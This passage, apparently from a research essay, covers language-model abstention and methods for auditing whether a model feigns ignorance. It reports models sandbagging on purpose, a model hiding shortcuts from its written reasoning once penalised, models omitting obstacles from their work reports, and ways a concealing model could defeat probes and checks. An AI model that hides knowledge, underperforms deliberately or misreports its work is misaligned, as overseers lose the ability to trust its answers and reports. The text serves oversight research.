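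In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose printing a confidence target in each question, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", along with the matching penalty for mistakes. They want existing benchmarks to adopt these targets, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the scores that reward guessing. Santosh Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described this work as "entirely theoretical". The paper contains no experiment on whether a model that abstains has the answer.

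Some recent tests do penalise errors. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes two more. AA-Omniscience also sets the penalty for an error equal to the reward for a right answer. Only three of the 36 models in its 2025 results scored above zero, the score a model would get for never answering. The FACTS leaderboard reports how often models hedge alongside their accuracy.

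Ravikumar also rescored older SimpleQA results for eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With a penalty of 1, all eight scored below zero. GPT-4o fell from second place on accuracy to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 all scored above zero at the same penalty: Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.43 per question, Claude Opus 4.5 0.07, GPT-5 0.05 and Grok 4 0.02.

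None of these scores shows why a model didn't answer. SimpleQA has a single category for non-answers, "not attempted", which a grader assigns after reading the model's text, so an evasive reply can count the same as a plain "I don't know". Ravikumar argues that researchers use "abstention" for four different things and should credit only one of them on ordinary benchmarks.

| What researchers call abstention | When it occurs | Where Ravikumar would score it |
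|---|---|---|
| The "I don't know" of a mathematical theorem | A system that reasons consistently would otherwise have to make something up | Nowhere, because nobody can measure it directly |
| Abstention from low confidence | The model's confidence is below a threshold | Ordinary benchmarks |
| Safety refusal | A policy rules out the natural answer | Separate safety tests |
| Partial answer | A full answer isn't justified, but some information is available | Left open |

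The theorem in the first row, by Bastounis and colleagues (2024), shows that a system that always answers, and answers every rewording of a question consistently, must go wrong infinitely often on some classes of problems, even in basic arithmetic.

Feigned ignorance fits none of the four rows. A grader who sees only the text would put it in the second row and give it credit. Ravikumar's rescoring can't detect it either, since it uses published counts of right, wrong and unattempted questions.

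### Stating the price of an error in the prompt

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether models abstain more often when told that wrong answers carry a larger penalty. It gave 11 leading models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, and announced penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty made little difference. They abstained so rarely that there were few cases in which they could have been withholding an answer they knew.

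Kalai and colleagues got a stronger response in 2026 using SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. They told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that abstaining would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. With one exception, the models abstained more as this reward rose, but they still answered too often. At the two highest settings, all four would have scored better by never answering.

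The same experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
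|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed mostly errors, but it also suppressed correct answers to 3–13% of all questions. Few of these answers are likely to be withheld knowledge in the strict sense, because a model that gives two different answers to the same question has low confidence in both, and some of its guesses will be right by luck.

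One comparison by Kalai and colleagues comes close to measuring withheld knowledge, though that was not its purpose. When they asked GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions again and told it to make its best guess, the share it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. If the new instruction changed nothing else and the model guessed sincerely, only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to give. The model therefore mostly abstained on questions it could not answer, although it should probably abstain even more, since it was wrong more often than right when it chose to answer.

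### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested directly for withheld answers. They asked the model for an answer and its confidence, and told it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, so answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. The prompt also listed five principles, such as "Always tell the truth". Whenever the model abstained, they prompted it again and required an answer, to see whether it would have been right.

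The table compares this prompt with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The questions come from PopQA, a test that emphasises little-known facts. The last column gives the share of the model's right answers that it first held back.

| Model and prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain instruction | 29% | 22% | 53% |
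| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain instruction | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain instruction | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 20% |

The small Llama model's results are an extreme case of a prompt changing only how often a model abstains. Without special instructions, the model answered about 30% of the questions correctly. When instructed to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, it did so on almost every question. Its selective risk fell from 68% to 12%, which would look like an improvement to anyone who considered only that measure.

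Zong and colleagues measure how well abstention targets wrong answers, rather than how often the model abstains, by subtracting the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. Random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1. GPT-5 mini scored 0.44 with their prompt and 0.35 with the plain instruction. Their full prompt scored higher than two simpler versions in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test.

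The error rate over all questions, including the forced answers, changed only modestly between prompts. The prompts therefore hardly affected what the models could answer. They made the given answers more reliable by changing which answers the models withheld.

GPT-5 mini was right about a fifth of the time when forced to answer questions it had abstained on. Most of these abstentions were probably sincere, because the model usually gave its forced answers a confidence between 10% and 40%, well below the announced threshold of 70%. However, this evidence depends on the model's own report, and a model that hid its knowledge when it abstained could also understate its confidence when forced to answer.

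The model also didn't follow the announced rewards and penalties closely. In a version of the prompt without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was more than 99% sure. The share of wrong answers it withheld stayed at about 48%. They then restored the original penalty and raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, so that abstaining scored higher than any answer. The model still gave 68% of its correct answers. The size of the reward clearly influenced how often it abstained, but not through any calculation of expected points.

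The full prompt may not be necessary for every model. When the researchers ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by its stated confidence and kept the top 56%, they held back 18% of the right answers, compared with 19% with the full prompt. On the other two models, the full prompt did better than this ranking.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the text that a model learns from doesn't stop it from making up answers. Suppose 80% of the birthday questions in the text are answered with a date and the rest with "I don't know". A model that learns to imitate the text will also name a date about 80% of the time for people whose birthdays it has never seen, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for facts without any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a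 model trained only to imitate that text should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions, so later training has to teach it when to abstain instead of imitating.

Mohamadi and colleagues penalize errors during that later training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, and adjusts the model after each batch of problems. In the first experiment, they trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They used a different penalty λ for each copy, ranging from 0 to 20.

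With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties from 1 to 10 cut errors to a few percent or less, and these models abstained far more often on hard puzzles (60–95%) than on easy ones (5–15%). At a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on everything.

With a penalty of 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the early peak in abstention as temporary overcaution in a model that had already learned to solve puzzles. If so, a developer who stopped training at that peak would have released a model that made very few errors but abstained on many puzzles it could solve.

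In the second experiment, they trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics.

| Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | close to 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 1 removed 5 points of wrong answers and 1 point of right ones. A penalty of 10 removed less than 9 points of wrong answers and almost 26 points of right ones, so roughly three quarters of the abstentions at that penalty replaced answers that would have been right. These abstentions could still be sincere, since with a penalty of 10 a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and a model that is 75% sure should abstain. But an average of 75% could also come from a mixture of problems the model could solve reliably and problems it couldn't solve at all. Distinguishing these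 cases would require forced answers and confidence estimates for individual problems, which the experiment's main results don't include.

Another test in the same paper shows how often the models could answer questions they had first declined. The researchers repeated each question until the model answered, up to 64 times. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% right to 92.5%, while its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. So it eventually solved about four in five of the puzzles it had first declined. Each attempt starts a new chain of reasoning, which may succeed where the previous one failed. The model's first "I don't know" is therefore best read as "I didn't work it out this time", because a claim that it couldn't solve the puzzle would usually have been false.

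The meaning of "I don't know" also depends on a training penalty for wrong answers that users never see. A model trained with a penalty of 10 declines questions that one trained with a penalty of 1 would answer. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. For now, a developer who wants a particular threshold has to choose it before training, and should tell users what it is.

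Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, do not reward a language model for abstaining. They add a small component that reads the model's internal state after a question and predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly. They first train this component, without human labels, to predict how often 20 sampled answers agree with the model's main answer. They then train it on a small number of questions labelled for whether the model's answers are right. With 1,000 labelled questions, it reached about 98% of the performance it achieved with more than 560,000.

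This approach lets whoever uses the model set the threshold, and the model gains nothing by saying "I don't know". But like Yang and colleagues' expected accuracy, it estimates what a model can do from sampled answers. If the model hid a fact in all 20 samples, the new component would learn to predict low confidence for that fact.

### Fourteen models at the edge of their knowledge

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested fourteen models in August 2026 on 3,000 questions that the models were unlikely to be able to answer. The questions were divided equally among four types: questions about invented people, places and works; questions about events after the model's training data end; questions about very obscure facts; and questions about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer. The models could not search the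 web or reason at length before responding.

The table shows six of the fourteen. The first column of results includes both abstentions and answers that the model qualified.

| Model | Abstained or hedged | Unqualified and right | Unqualified and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 9% | 54% |
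| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% |

The differences are large, though a check against human graders suggested that the automatic grading exaggerates them somewhat. When the researchers put the missing answers back, nearly all the models found them. The differences therefore don't come from an inability to read the documents, and the models that had abstained did so because the answers were missing.

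This control detects a model that abstains whatever the document contains. It doesn't detect a model that withholds facts it learned in training, and the benchmark's main score would reward such withholding. The score combines restraint (weight 0.30), avoidance of unqualified false statements (0.45) and the accuracy of stated confidence (0.25). Leaving confidence aside, "I don't know" earns 0.75 on each question, an unqualified right answer earns 0.45 and an unqualified wrong answer earns nothing. The models gave right, unqualified answers to 23.6% of the obscure questions, so they had learned some of the facts that Şenol and colleagues expected them to lack. Each model would have scored better on the first two parts by answering "I don't know" to those questions too.

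After each reply, Şenol and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and told it to report 0 if it had given no real answer. The models often didn't do this. The share of abstentions followed by a 0 ranged from 7% to 80%, with a median of 36%. When they broke the rule, most models usually reported 1, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mainly gave figures such as 0.95 or 0.98. The researchers think these figures probably express confidence in the decision to abstain, and they exclude them from the score. A high number after "I don't know" is therefore poor evidence that a model is hiding an answer. Zong and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by requiring a best guess first, so that the confidence referred to a particular answer.

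### Leaving things out without saying "I don't know"

A model can also withhold something that nobody asked about, and a score based on answers and abstentions doesn't measure this. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reports that during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, where it sometimes admitted to taking them. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

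Although the accident didn't involve abstention, training a model to say "I don't know" carries a similar risk. The penalty was supposed to change what the model did, but much of its effect was on what the model wrote. A reward for admitting ignorance could likewise teach a model to say it doesn't know, whether or not that is true. Reinforced Hesitation partly protects against this, because a model that abstains on a question it can answer gives up the point for a right answer, though it loses little by abstaining near the threshold.

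OpenAI reported more ordinary omissions in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If the instructions changed only what the models reported, the models must often have detected the obstacle already.

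## Auditing a claim of ignorance

When a witness claims to have forgotten something, a prosecutor can contradict the claim by pointing to what the witness remembered on another occasion. An auditor of an AI system can look for similar evidence but, unlike a prosecutor, can also ask thousands of test questions or examine the system's internal states, for example.

### Forcing an answer

The most direct check is to ask again without allowing abstention. Suppose a developer says its system abstains whenever it is less than 75% confident. An auditor collects 400 questions on which the system abstained, requires it to give a best guess on each, and finds that 340 of the guesses (85%) are right. If every abstention followed the stated rule and the system's confidence was accurate, the system would get at most 300 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 8.7.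 The result is 4.6 standard deviations above 300, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million audits.

This is strong evidence that the system could answer more than its abstentions implied, but it doesn't show why. The system may be underconfident, or it may have found answers on the second attempt that it missed on the first, as Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle-solving models did. The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. If they form 40 groups of ten, and the system gets each group either all right or all wrong, 85% is only about 1.5 standard deviations above 75%.

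A low score doesn't rule out withholding either. Suppose the system withholds 100 answers that it is sure of and sincerely abstains on 300 questions that it would get right 40% of the time. Its forced answers to all 400 questions are right 55% of the time, well below the threshold. If the 100 withheld answers all concern valves, an auditor who tests that topic separately will find them, provided the system gives its real best guess.

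*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on logic questions. The models had to judge whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements, and every conclusion was definitely one or the other. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Offering "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

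The researchers then removed the third option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but declined to. However, a model that was 66% sure of each answer would be right to abstain under a 75% threshold. A model would also average 66% if it knew 32% of the answers and guessed the rest, but in that case it would have withheld many answers it knew.

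The models' explanations were more clearly wrong. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the question had no answer. The models attributed the abstention to the question in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

Whether a model claims ignorance can also depend on how the question is worded. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model claimed ignorance only when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model admitted ignorance when asked directly but made up a detailed answer when the question began with that phrase. An auditor should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a model can or can't answer.

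Auditors can also estimate the confidence threshold a model actually uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve relating a model's confidence to how often it abstains, and finds the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. If a developer had announced a threshold of 75% and the curve gave 90%, the model would be withholding answers that users had been promised. The paper also measures whether a question's difficulty or subject predicts abstention independently of confidence, which auditors could use to find topics on which a model is unusually reluctant to answer.

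Scientist AI would make part of this audit easier. Its predictor returns a probability before separate software decides whether to release it, so an auditor could read the withheld probabilities in a log. The log wouldn't help if the predictor itself had returned 0.5.

### Scores below chance

A system can try to hide its knowledge by giving wrong answers when forced to guess. But if it is wrong more often than random guessing would be, the wrong answers are evidence of knowledge. Psychologists use this principle to detect feigned memory loss.

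*The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes a two-choice test for defendants who claim not to remember a crime. The examiner takes details from police reports or witness statements and asks the defendant to choose between each one and a plausible false alternative. Somebody with no memory of the crime should pick the true detail about half the time. With 100 questions, the probability of getting 35 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.002. A defendant who scores 35 has probably recognised many of the true details and avoided them.

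The test works only if both options look equally likely to someone who doesn't know the answer. Most people who don't know which American state is closest to Africa wrongly choose Florida, so a test full of such questions would make honest people seem to be avoiding the right answer. An examiner can guard against this by first giving the test to people who know nothing about the crime.

A score near chance doesn't prove ignorance, because a person who knew every answer could get the same score by tossing a coin for each question. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that about 40% of people told to feign a deficit choose wrong answers on purpose, while 45–50% mix right and wrong answers to stay near chance. In laboratory studies, below-chance scoring therefore detected only 40–60% of the people who were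 feigning, though it correctly classified about 95% of those who weren't.

Orthey and colleagues tried to catch people who mix right and wrong answers. They asked 73 people with normal colour vision to feign red-green blindness while picking the green square from a pair 100 times. People who try to look random usually alternate between right and wrong answers about 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. Counting alternations helped somewhat, making a randomly chosen feigner look more suspicious than a randomly chosen simulated colour-blind person 69% of the time. For half of the participants, the researchers also varied how faint the squares were. About 28% of this group, compared with the 5% expected by chance, were detected because their errors depended on how faint the colours looked. An AI system with access to a random number generator could easily avoid both mistakes.

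Another kind of test compares the examinee with people who really have the condition. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, which shows people 50 drawings and then tests whether they recognise them. Patients with brain disorders do quite well, so a score below 45 suggests feigning, even if it is far above chance. An auditor of an AI system would need a similar comparison group, such as models trained on the same data without the facts in question.

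Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the below-chance test on three small language models. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Cacioli told the models to deliberately underperform on 500 questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, mostly chose the fifth or sixth option, wherever the right answer was. On physics questions whose right answer was fifth, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

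When Cacioli gave Qwen-2.5-7B a more specific instruction, to choose the least likely answer, it got only 2.4% of the economics questions right. The model could evidently recognise right answers and avoid them, but it didn't do so when told only to underperform. A test for below-chance scores would also have missed Llama's underperformance, but an auditor would have noticed it immediately by comparing the options Llama chose with and without the instruction to underperform.

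### Checking whether the question had an answer

Nobody can know the answers to some questions in advance. Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether a new policy will reduce unemployment, and half of all advisers are competent. In 30% of cases the evidence settles the question, and a competent adviser knows the answer. In the other 70%, a competent adviser knows that nobody can tell. An incompetent adviser knows neither the answer nor whether the evidence settles it. All advisers want the minister to think they are competent.

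Suppose the minister waits to see whether unemployment falls and checks only whether the adviser was right. If every adviser without an answer admitted it, competent advisers would make up 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.50), or 41%, of those who said "I don't know". An adviser who guessed instead would be right half the time, and the minister would then be certain that the adviser was competent, because only competent advisers would be giving answers. Guessing therefore earns an average reputation of 50%, compared with 41% for admitting ignorance, so even competent advisers who know the question is unanswerable have a reason to guess.

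Suppose the minister checks only whether the question was answerable, perhaps by asking a panel to review the evidence. A competent adviser who guesses at an unanswerable question will look incompetent, because no competent adviser would claim to know. Saying "I don't know" gives the adviser a reputation of 50%, since half of the advisers who say it about such questions are competent. An incompetent adviser who guesses looks competent only in the 30% of cases that had an answer, for an average reputation of 30%. Saying "I don't know" gives that adviser a reputation of 50% in the 70% of cases without an answer and zero in the others, for an average of 35%. Both kinds of adviser now do best by admitting ignorance.

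Checking the outcome fails because a competent adviser facing an unanswerable question knows no more about the outcome than an incompetent one. But the competent adviser knows that the question is unanswerable, so a check on answerability can reward this knowledge. The incompetent adviser's honesty depends on what share of questions have answers. If half of them did, this adviser would again have a reason to guess.

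Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) show in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* that payments based on predictions can still distinguish experts from non-experts when expertise is the ability to acquire information.

An auditor of an AI system can create answerable and unanswerable versions of the same question, as Şenol and colleagues did by removing answers from documents and then putting them back. This exposes a system that claims an answer isn't in the document when it is. But a system may be unable to answer a question that somebody else could. The product of two secret primes determines both primes, yet a system that can't factor it is telling the truth when it says "I don't know". A system with a hidden goal may also care little about seeming competent, in which case the minister's check would give it no reason to be honest.

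### Predicting pairs of answers

A system may also attribute its abstention to chance. Two observations can help test that claim, as they did with the two engineers who gave the same probability that a valve was defective. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, and another knows only that it has either two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of 50%, but only the second could improve the forecast by learning more about the coin.

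In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train models to reveal this difference. The model predicts two independent answers to the same question, and can use the first when predicting the second. The researchers call this cheating, because a student who doesn't know an answer can benefit from looking at someone else's. Seeing one head leaves the probability of another at 50% for the fair coin, but raises it to 100% for the coin with identical sides.

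Let p be the probability that the model gives to an answer, and q the probability it gives to the same answer after seeing it once. Then

V = p × (q − p)

V is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the other. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between p and the true probability. It follows that in at least 95% of cases, the gap is smaller than √(V / 0.05), so a V of 0.0005 puts the true probability within 10 percentage points of p.

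They tested the idea on a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Any one sentence has a low probability, partly because there are many true things to say. Asked about the 2,506th digit, which it hadn't learned, the model gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%. When it was shown that sentence as another answer to the question, the probability rose to 3.2%. The ratio of these figures, 0.25, measures confidence while correcting for the choice of wording. For well-calibrated models, the ratio can't exceed 1, and the share of such statements that are false should be at most 1 minus the ratio. The results mostly fitted this limit, though the model occasionally produced ratios above 1.

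The method also did well on photographs that people label differently. The best model trained on pairs estimated its squared error at 0.054 when the true figure was 0.052. A group of eight ordinary networks, whose disagreement researchers often use as a measure of ignorance, estimated 0.014 when the true figure was 0.053.

With two real answers for each question, an auditor can test a system's claims without assuming that it is calibrated. Suppose the system gives every coin a 50% probability of heads. The auditor tosses each coin twice, counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, and calculates

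(first result − 0.5) × (second result − 0.5)

Suppose an auditor flips each coin twice, scores heads as 1 and tails as 0, subtracts 0.5 from each score, and multiplies the two results. The product averages 0 for fair coins and is always 0.25 for coins with identical sides. If every coin has either two heads or two tails, and the system knows which but claims they are all fair, the auditor can detect the lie because the average is 0.25 instead of 0. But the system could instead claim that each coin has identical sides and that it doesn't know which kind each one is. The expected average would then be 0.25, so the test wouldn't detect the lie. Pair prediction can therefore show that a system is wrongly attributing outcomes to chance, but not that it is pretending not to know them.

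It also needs questions with more than one independent answer. Two doctors can label the same scan, but it can't be used to check a question like whether the plant's main valve will fail this year, because the year can't be repeated to get a second answer.

### Proving calibration without revealing the model

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a provider can make a model artificially uncertain about chosen groups of cases without making its predictions less accurate. A lender could use this to send unwanted applicants to a slow manual review while appearing merely cautious.

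An auditor can detect understated confidence by collecting a reference set of cases with known answers and sorting the model's predictions into bins by confidence. If the model is about 60% confident in the predictions in one bin but 95% of them are right, it is understating its confidence by 35 percentage points. The model fails if the gap in any bin exceeds a limit the auditor has announced.

Providers may not want to show their models to an auditor, so Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The provider first commits to a model, which fixes its parameters without disclosing them. It then proves that it ran this model on every reference case, put each prediction in the right bin and calculated the gaps correctly. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. Similar proofs can show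 that a customer's prediction came from the same model, so the provider can't pass the audit with one model and use another.

The table shows what happened when the researchers added artificial uncertainty to five models. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy and confidence in the bin where the cases with artificial uncertainty fell.

| Task | Cases affected | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap | Proof time per case |
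|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying synthetic points | 5.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 37 | 0.03 seconds |
| Sorting photographs into 20 categories | 1.0% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 58 | Under 333 seconds |
| Estimating age from faces | 22.9% | 56.9% | 57.0% | 33 | 333 seconds |
| Predicting loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Predicting income | 8.4% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 9 | 0.73 seconds |

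Checking accuracy alone would have revealed nothing. The calibration gaps are large for the first three models and smaller for the two that use personal and financial data, so the auditor's limit matters more for those two. The proofs are fast enough for small models, but at 333 seconds per case, proofs for a reference set of 1,000 faces would take almost four days.

The reference set also has to include the affected cases. In the loan experiment, these were people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. An auditor whose reference set contained few such people could miss the problem. Failing the audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.

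The check works because the altered model still favours the right answer. A lender would want this because it needs accurate predictions for its own use. But a selective predictor that returns exactly 0.5 for a chosen set of statements favours neither answer. If half of those statements are true, the predictor is perfectly calibrated on them. An auditor who asks about every statement and its negation guarantees that half are true, so this predictor will pass.

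### Looking inside the model

Two models can both say "I don't know" when only one has the answer, and their internal states may differ. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one internal source of abstention. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, and internal features associated with familiar names suppressed that default. If a name was familiar but the model didn't have the requested fact, this suppression could lead it to make up an answer. An auditor might look for the opposite error, where the model has the fact but still declines by default. Finding the default active would explain the abstention, but the auditor would still need separate evidence about whether the model had the answer.

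Ling and colleagues looked for such evidence in the written reasoning of their three models. A separate program classified the reasoning behind 40.6% of the models' abstentions as having reached the correct answer before the model chose "Unknown". The program is imprecise. When the models had no "Unknown" option, it failed to find the correct answer in about a third of their reasoning, even though they answered about 79% of the questions correctly.

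Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when nothing encourages it to hide the answer. For each question, Dingeto records the model's internal state at each option and subtracts the average for the wrong options from the state for the right one. The average of these differences is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to recognition. On a new question, the method picks the option whose internal state is furthest along that direction.

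Dingeto told eight models to give answers they knew were wrong. The method identified the hidden right answer 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% by chance. It also identified 85% of the answers hidden by a model trained to underperform. After unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, the method's success rate fell to the level seen on questions the model had never been able to answer.

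The direction also influences the model's choices. When Dingeto added it to the internal state for a wrong option, one model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

These models hid their knowledge by giving wrong answers, so the results don't directly measure how well the method would detect a false "I don't know". A model might also recognize the right answer among several options without being able to produce it. To flag concealment on multiple-choice questions, the method needs an earlier version of the same model for comparison. Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to disguise its recognition can defeat the method.

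*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes, small programs that read a model's internal states, to detect statements the model believes are false. A false "I don't know" could count as such a statement, but evasion, silence and "noprediction" would not, because they state no falsehood. The paper also notes that it is generally hard to tell whether a model believes something. One of its tests is whether the model must have absorbed a fact to do as well as it did in training. Building a detector for feigned ignorance requires similar examples, in which it is already clear that the model knows the answer.

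### Spot checks

Auditing every abstention would be expensive, but random audits can deter feigned ignorance if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a forecaster gains 3 from some outside source by staying silent. It gives up 0.8, which is what a forecaster who was 95% sure would lose by abstaining when the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, was 3. The net gain from silence is 2.2. An audit detects the feigned ignorance half the time, and detection carries a penalty of 20, so each audit costs the forecaster 10 on average. Silence stops being profitable when

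audit rate × 0.5 × 20 ≥ 3 − 0.8

The auditor therefore has to check at least 22% of abstentions. With a penalty of 100, 4.4% would be enough. But if an audit detected feigned ignorance only 10% of the time and the penalty stayed at 20, even auditing every abstention wouldn't remove the incentive to feign it. The audits also have to be unpredictable, because a forecaster who knew which abstentions the auditor would skip could safely feign ignorance on those.

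Mistaken accusations limit how strict the auditor can be. Suppose audits also wrongly flag 10% of sincere abstentions. At an audit rate of 22% and a penalty of 20 per flagged abstention, the average penalty for an honest "I don't know" is 0.44. A forecaster with no outside stake would start answering at 64% confidence instead of 75%, so some honest abstentions would become guesses. Raising the penalty per flag and auditing less often doesn't help if the average penalty stays the same.

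During training, the penalty can be a lower reward. However, if developers penalise whatever an internal probe flags, the model may learn to defeat the probe. They could instead use forced answers to set the reward and keep the probe for audits. After deployment, an audit has consequences only if people act on it, for instance by retraining or withdrawing the system.

### When the auditor doesn't know the answer

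To score forced answers or check calibration, an auditor must know the correct answers. This holds for forced answers whether the auditor looks for results above a threshold or below chance. To check answerability, the auditor must know whether the available evidence settles the question. Pair prediction needs two independent answers to each question, but nobody has to know the true probability. Dingeto's method usually uses questions with known answers to find the direction that corresponds to recognition, but it can find a similar direction without them. Either way, an auditor can then apply the direction to questions with unknown answers.

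Spot checks depend on how the auditor detects feigned ignorance. Suppose the auditor relies on forced answers and knows the answers to only 10% of the questions on which the system abstains. If the system can't tell which questions these are, the auditor can check all of them and raise the penalty from 20 to 44, which deters feigned ignorance as much as auditing 22% of abstentions did at the lower penalty. But if the system can tell, perhaps because the auditor's questions are easier or look like an exam, it could be honest about those and feign ignorance about the rest. Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding a system correctly on questions people can check doesn't guarantee honesty on questions where their judgement fails.

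Some answers can be checked later. An auditor could require the system to answer the question about the valve now, seal the answer so that nobody acts on it, and score it at the end of the year. This wouldn't work for a plan that people cancel, or for the SmartVault's diamond if nobody can ever inspect it except through the camera. For such questions, the main remaining evidence is the system's internal state. The auditor can check a reading of that state only on questions people can answer, and has to assume that the same signals of recognition appear when the system has information that no person has.
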